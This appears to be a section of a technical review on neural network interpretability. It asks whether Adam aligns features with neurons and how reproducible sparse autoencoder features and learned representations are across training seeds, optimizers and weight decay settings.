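Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it might encourage features to line up with single neurons. Experiments on outlier dimensions in language models show that Adam can concentrate activity in a few coordinates. But a coordinate with large values doesn't necessarily represent one concept, and the experiments did not test whether these coordinates were easy to interpret.

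Adam's updates depend on the neuron axes, but this does not show that Adam pulls features toward them. If a feature's gradient is much larger on one neuron than on another, sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, still moves the feature's direction equally along both, which spreads the feature over two neurons.

A study would also have to separate any effect of Adam from that of the nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer, which already distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Models trained with Muon also have this function, so they could develop monosemantic neurons even though Muon's updates do not favour those axes.

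There appears to be no published test of the hypothesis. One suitable experiment would be to train the same transformer with Adam and with OrthoAdam, which calculates Adam's steps along randomly rotated axes, and compare the neurons at equal loss. If Adam produced more neurons with a single meaning, its dependence on the axes would be a likely cause. The comparison would need several random seeds per optimizer, because the features that share a neuron can vary by chance. Kim's *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation* used 20 seeds for each of five regularization methods, and a similar design would suit this question.

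## Whether the same features return in another training run

Researchers can test whether features return in another training run by retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same network or by retraining the network itself from a new random seed. Any disagreement between SAEs trained on the same network comes from the SAEs' own training, whereas a retrained network may have learned something different. Most studies retrain only the SAE, so they cannot show whether the network's optimizer or weight decay makes its features more repeatable. In this section, spread means the overlap between directions in an SAE's dictionary or, for retrained networks, the angles and distances between activation vectors.

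### Matching two dictionaries

The features in an SAE's dictionary have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give it the same partner, and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

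A cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But the threshold is lenient, because two directions that just meet it are 46 degrees apart.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their features. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Some of the unmatched features had convincing explanations, so a single SAE misses interpretable features that another finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful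 way but does not list all the features a network uses.

A stricter threshold always lowers the shared percentage. Averages need no threshold, but they don't show how features differ. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between the dictionaries of TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations for each input. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, in which case all pass the 0.7 threshold, or 60 percent of pairs could match perfectly while the rest have a similarity of 0.5, in which case only 60 percent pass.

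Results also vary widely at the same threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched two features only if each was the other's nearest neighbour, and found that only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched at 0.7. The main reason is more likely to be differences between the networks, or in how long the SAEs trained, than the matching rule, because Paulo and Belrose got almost the same percentage when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with a nearest-neighbour search.

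### Same subspace, different directions

Two SAEs can describe the same part of the activation space and still have no matching features. Suppose one SAE covers a four-dimensional subspace with a direction along each axis, and the other uses

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

Each set consists of four perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same subspace. But every cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is ½ or −½, so no vectors match at a threshold of 0.7 and all of them match at 0.5.

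Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They then measured how often each feature returned in the other runs, comparing decoder vectors with a threshold of 0.7. About 52 percent of features were stable, returning in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, returning in at most 5 percent.

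The unstable features mattered less to the network. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features, and they responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

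As a group, however, the unstable features were reproducible, since the main directions of one run's unstable features also described those of other runs well. Their effective rank was lower than that of stable features, at 59 to 65 percent of the number of dimensions compared with about 80 percent. To test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 unrestricted features and 20 features confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into few dimensions is therefore enough to make them unstable, though unstable features in language models may have other causes too.

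Twenty directions in one plane must overlap heavily, so this experiment links overlap to poor reproducibility. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a link between a feature's stability and how crowded its neighbourhood is.

The type of SAE also matters. In the table, a ReLU SAE uses an L1 penalty to keep most features inactive, and a JumpReLU SAE learns an activation threshold for each feature.

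| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. JumpReLU matched the larger TopK model's reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, but it used more active features per token. More training did not remove the instability. In the main TopK setup, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

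Measuring stability can also reveal a problem that is not apparent from explanation scores. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that very few features were stable, even though automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

### A weight penalty on the SAE

Regularizing the SAE can make its features more repeatable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. Because their SAEs kept every decoder vector at length one, the penalty in practice acted only on the encoder. It raised the share of strictly matched features from under 2 percent to 22.5 percent on images of handwritten digits. They then trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and four values of k.

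| Measurement | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live features, k = 40 | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live features strictly shared across seeds | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Average absolute overlap, k = 40 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| Average absolute overlap, k = 320 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Sampled features with a valid explanation, k = 40 | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Steering success, given a valid explanation, k = 40 | 6.3% | 13.0% |

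A feature counts as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1, and as strictly shared if it passes Paulo and Belrose's test. The overlaps are measured between the decoder vectors of live features.

The penalty killed about 90 percent of the features, leaving 1,699. About 35 percent of these, or 600, were shared, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the penalty did more than remove features without a match. But an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features might do as well, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the smaller dictionary size explains much of the benefit, but they did not train a smaller SAE to check.

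Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute overlap of 0.035, and the surviving features fell below that level for k of 80 or more. A full dictionary of 16,384 directions could spread out only slightly better than random, because the Welch bound limits its root-mean-square overlap to at least 0.0435, compared with 0.0442 for random directions. For 1,700 directions the bound is 0.037, so shrinking the dictionary makes a clearly better-than-random spread possible.

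Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, to push the text toward the feature's concept. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live features from each SAE, tried each feature that had a valid explanation on three prompts, and had a language model judge whether the text had changed as expected. The success rate roughly doubled with regularization, from 6.3 percent (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0 percent (72 of 555). However, 115 of the regularized SAE's sampled features had no valid explanation, so they were not tested. If all of them counted as failures, its success rate would be 8.0 percent, not far above the unregularized SAE's 6.3 percent.

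Jedryszek and Crook tested steering only at k = 40, where overlap was almost the same with and without the penalty, so lower overlap cannot explain the improvement in steering. They attribute the improvement to the removal of weak and redundant features.

### Aligned training and shared starting points

Another method improves stability without killing features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that in ordinary SAEs many features have encoder and decoder vectors that are nearly perpendicular, and that these features tend to be hard to interpret and absent from other runs. Their method forces the dot product of each feature's encoder vector e and decoder vector d to equal 1. It trains a free vector a instead of e and sets

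e = a + (1 − a·d) d/‖d‖².

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.2, 0.5), then e is (1, 0.5), and e·d is 1. The encoder can still differ from the decoder, but only in directions perpendicular to d. An activation equal to d now produces a reading of 1 before any bias, which is the strength needed to reconstruct it.

In SAEs with about 4,000 features, roughly 20 percent of the features in standard ReLU models never activated, and aligned training reduced that share to nearly zero. On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 65,000 features, aligned training also made the decoder vectors of different runs more similar throughout training. An SAE can therefore become more repeatable without losing most of its dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung compare average similarity rather than the strict percentage of shared features, so we cannot tell whether their gain is larger than the L2 penalty's. They also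 do not report whether the directions within a dictionary overlap less.

Features can appear stable across training runs because every run started from the same values. Archetypal SAEs, which tie dictionary entries to the data, had seemed unusually stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces this to an initialization that all the runs shared. On a vision model, the instability score was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal SAEs. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared values scored 0.068, making them the most stable of the three.

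### What an even arrangement leaves free

When a network is retrained, the coordinates of its new activation space need not correspond to the old ones. If all the feature vectors have the same lengths and the same angles between them in two runs, one set must be a rotation of the other, possibly combined with a reflection, but it could be any rotation. Specifying a rotation in 768 dimensions requires 294,528 independent angles.

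Two training runs that spread features evenly can produce the same angles between features while every feature points in a different direction. For example, one network might place cats, dogs and cars at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and another at 50, 170 and 290 degrees. Both arrangements are regular simplexes, but the two "cat" directions have a cosine of only 0.64. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation would bring that cosine close to zero.

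Some even arrangements, like the square in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, also allow features to take different positions relative to one another, unless similarity in the data determines the layout. Four features at the corners of a square have three distinct layouts, depending on which feature is opposite the first, and five features in a pentagon have 12. A simplex has only one, because all its angles are equal and a rotation or reflection can undo any exchange of labels.

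Privileged axes remove much of the freedom to rotate features. An arbitrary rotation of ReLU neurons would change the network's behaviour, although swapping two neurons along with their connections would not. Adam's updates also depend on the axes, enough that attention heads that start as rotated copies of each other do not stay that way. But where a feature ends up can still depend on chance, which is consistent with three Pythia runs whose largest sink coordinates did not overlap.

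Researchers therefore need to align two networks before comparing their directions, or compare something that rotation does not affect. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, measured the mismatch between two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds. As a fraction of the width of the activation cloud, the mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and common rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. Part of this improvement is automatic, because reordering is a special case of the other two. The remaining error shows that the models were not exact rotated copies of each other.

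Independent component analysis identifies axes from the data alone by finding the directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve. In the Pythia pair, it closed 25 percent of the gap between reordering and rotation without information about which activations corresponded.

Nelson and colleagues prove that networks with the same outputs have nearly the same internal activations up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the later layers do not stretch or squeeze distances much. In their tests with pairs of small autoencoders, the runs agreed more closely when the decoders distorted distances less. Regularization that limits such distortion could therefore make the geometry more repeatable, but the theorem still allows the activations to differ by a rotation.

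### Language models trained from different seeds

Comparing when neurons activate avoids the problem of coordinates. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models, then subtracted the correlation that the same search found after randomly mixing that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

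Only about 1.3 percent of neurons in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M passed the test for universality, compared with 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning, such as a letter of the alphabet, a comma in the previous position or a medical context. They activated less often than other neurons in their layer and usually had larger weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appear early in training, that more than 80 percent remain universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them significantly raises the loss.

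Despite the low percentage, the other features may still return, because one model may represent with a single neuron what another spreads over several. But researchers have found clear roles for far more than 1 to 4 percent of the neurons in some models, so the low percentage does suggest that a neuron can have a clear role without reappearing in another training run.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of repeated runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model whose loss spiked during training. Simple classifiers could read parts of speech, sentiment and other properties from the activations about equally well in every run. Individual answers agreed less across seeds, with agreement of about 0.5 on two multiple-choice tests, where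 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The classifier results show that the same information returns, but not that it returns in the same direction, because researchers train a new classifier for each model and the classifier adapts to any rotation. Van der Wal and colleagues measured angles between classifiers, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run. All ten runs of each model size used the same hyperparameters, so they cannot show what effect a different optimizer or weight decay would have.

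### Weight decay across retrained networks

The most direct evidence on weight decay comes from models much simpler than language models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied a linear autoencoder, in which an encoder matrix E compresses the input and a decoder matrix W reconstructs it. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. V can rotate the hidden activations, which preserves the distances between them, or stretch them, which changes those distances.

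Weight decay discourages stretching the hidden coordinates but does not restrict rotating them. If one coordinate grows by a factor s and the decoder compensates, the sum of the squared weights changes in proportion to s² + 1/s². This expression is 2 at s = 1 and 4.25 at s = 2, so decay pushes the weights toward the unstretched version. A rotation leaves the sum unchanged, so decay has no effect on it. Without decay, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the stretch set by the starting weights, however much data the model sees.

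The experiments supported this account. Dai Shi and colleagues compared runs by nearest neighbours, distances and centered kernel alignment, which compares tables of dot products. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size agreed on any of the three measures. With decay, runs agreed reliably when there were at least 4,096 training examples. Starting from very small weights or forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights had the same effect.

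Decay made less difference in image classifiers with nonlinear layers. With decay, distances in a nine-dimensional layer near the output agreed in all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images. But nearest neighbours agreed in all 96 pairs even without decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Stretching caused about five times as much mismatch in distances when the last two weight matrices were trained with momentum as when they followed gradient flow. Decay removed this mismatch in both experiments that tested its effect.

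Other studies of weight decay reach different conclusions, partly because they ask for different kinds of agreement:

- *Learning the identity* (2026) shows that decay can fix the rotation when each layer's weights describe a change from the identity. Without decay, one layer can rotate the activations and the next can rotate them back. With decay, the smallest weights are zero, which means no rotation at all.
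- *Complete or Sparse* (2026) trained small networks with Adam and checked whether single neurons lined up with the known factors behind the data. Within a million updates, 3 of 10 runs succeeded without decay, and all 10 succeeded with a decay of 0.03.
- *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) slightly disturbed image classifiers during training and measured how far their activations diverged from those of undisturbed copies. The results looked much the same with weight decay as in the standard setup.
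- *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) finds that decay can reduce agreement. In its deep linear networks, noise from SGD makes independently trained networks align perfectly, and decay breaks the alignment by balancing the sizes of the layers.

The last result conflicts less with Dai Shi and colleagues' than it seems to. Their baseline is gradient descent with almost no noise, which leaves the stretch to chance, so decay adds a missing constraint. In the deep linear networks, noise already constrains the solution, and decay replaces that constraint with one that leaves the activations dependent on quantities specific to each network. Whether decay helps therefore depends on what would otherwise determine which of the equivalent solutions training reaches.

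Nobody seems to have pretrained language models from several seeds with each of two optimizers, such as Adam and Muon, or at each of two weight decay settings, and then measured whether the same features return. The PolyPythias runs could supply half of such a comparison, but the other half would require new runs with only the optimizer or the weight decay changed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem the broader question of how differently trained models come to resemble each other, including which measure of similarity to use.
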